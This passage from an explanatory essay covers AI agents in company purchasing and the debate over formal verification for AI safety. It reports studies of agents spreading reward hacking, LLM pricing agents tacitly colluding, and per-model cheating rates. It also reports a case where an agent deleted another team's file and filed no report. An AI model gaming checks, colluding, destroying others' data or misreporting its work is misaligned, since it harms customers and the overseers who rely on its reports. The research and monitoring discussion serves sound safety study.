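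In customer service, the change could be abrupt and triggered by particular incidents. This would be a problem for a company that compares each week's agent with the last and expects small differences. As in the naming game, a test without any history can miss the problem. *MemEvoBench* (2026) offers a more suitable kind of test, in which agents work with a memory that mixes correct knowledge with misleading content, including records of workflows contaminated by faulty tool outputs.

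A protocol proof would not have ruled out any of these declines, because the agents sent the same kinds of messages as before, with worse contents. A proof could still help limit the damage, for example by showing that a monthly cap on automatic approvals holds even if the approver has learned to please everyone.

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, and order splitting is a close relative. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions:

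- When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round.
- Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.
- After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.
- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record.
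- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The result for rejected cheats matters for runtime monitors because a monitor may block a split order while every agent that can read the rejection still learns the method. The company should therefore send rejected attempts to a log that other agents cannot read. Process algebra cannot define this behaviour, but it helps here because a proof about channels can show that other agents cannot read the log.

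### Tacit price collusion

The company's suppliers may use agents too, and those agents may keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two suppliers can each make a part for $60, and the company buys 100 a month at any price up to $100. If both charge $100 and split the orders, each earns 50 × $40 = $2,000 a month. A supplier that drops its price to $99 sells all 100 and earns $3,900 that month. If the other then cuts its price to $60 and keeps it there, the first supplier earns nothing more. If it had kept charging $100, it would have earned $4,000 in two months. A pricing agent that expects retaliation therefore has a reason not to undercut the other supplier.

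In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents repeatedly set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. Without being told to collude, the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Concern about price wars was one cause. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially affected how high prices went, and the findings extended to auctions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) connects this result to earlier work in which simpler learning programs learned to keep prices high in similar markets.

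In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acted as firms that sold several products and decided how much of each to produce. Total supply determined the price. The agents divided the market between them.

No protocol proof would have excluded these outcomes. A company that buys from two pricing agents can prove that they have no private channel, but each can still respond to the other's published prices. To check a rule such as "no price exceeds the competitive price", the company would have to know costs and demand, which a buyer seldom does. Sealed bids hide the latest prices, but a seller that loses an order can still infer something about its rival's bid. The company can only collect statistical evidence of high prices over many purchases.

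### Replacing one model with another

A new language model can make the agent behave very differently without changing the approver's pi-calculus term. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that these scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

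| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost 80 times that for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even within Google's models, switching from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise the rate from 8.0% to 62.8%. There are few scenarios, so the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% may be due to chance, and the rates may not apply to purchasing.

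### The dispute over formal verification for AI safety

Some researchers want to use proofs for much more than payments. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate safety, as builders of other safety-critical systems do. They propose a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model.

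Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification will offer little against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first premise is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers formally checked part of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing system, but they proved only that the design had no internal errors, not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

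Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that every guarantee concerns a model but replies that the model need not be exact. It has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a proof can use a model's upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without using the exact temperature. The process E, which represents all possible requesters, is such an over-approximation. It works because requesters can affect payments only through a few channels that the company controls.

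Dickson's second premise is that the worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a harmful virus, one would have to predict what any virus does to a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann answers that a model can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modelled the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs, and the robot went on to beat most human players. Ammann notes that this simplification had no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful but not that it can support a guarantee. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. A model that allows people to do anything is sound,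 but hardly any property that depends on people can be proved from it. The model would have to cover the manager who decides on large orders, and a persuasive agent might talk her into approving a bad one.

The third premise concerns the data a model also needs about the present state of the world. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann again replies that bounds require less information than exact predictions.

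Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé calls this unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications may include probabilities of harm. Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Both sides have a point, because Dickson also had in mind a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who make stronger claims about what proof can achieve. Ammann suggests that a system whose guarantees hold only for short periods should shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes a new check in time.

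She also recommends a runtime monitor that switches to a cautious backup when observations depart from the model. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. Another commenter objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but this overlooks the guarantee's dependence on the model.

The fourth premise is that AI will not help soon enough. Dickson expected AI to make proofs easier to find, but not to supply the models and specifications. AI has since made proofs easier to find, as with Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, and Ammann expects it to speed up modelling too. AI might also help with specifications by finding loopholes such as order splitting. The company could ask a capable model to get 20 laptops past the approver without involving the manager, then fix each loophole the model finds. This search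 would probably uncover order splitting within minutes, but it cannot show that no loopholes remain.

Finally, Dickson doubts that proofs can be passed between parties, although Dalrymple and colleagues hope that organisations which do not trust each other could all check the same proof. Someone who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them, and this is harder still for an AI system on a remote server. The purchasing company would have this problem with a proof about an approver that another firm hosts.

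In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop formally verified software. He does not regard this as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because a world that used only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.
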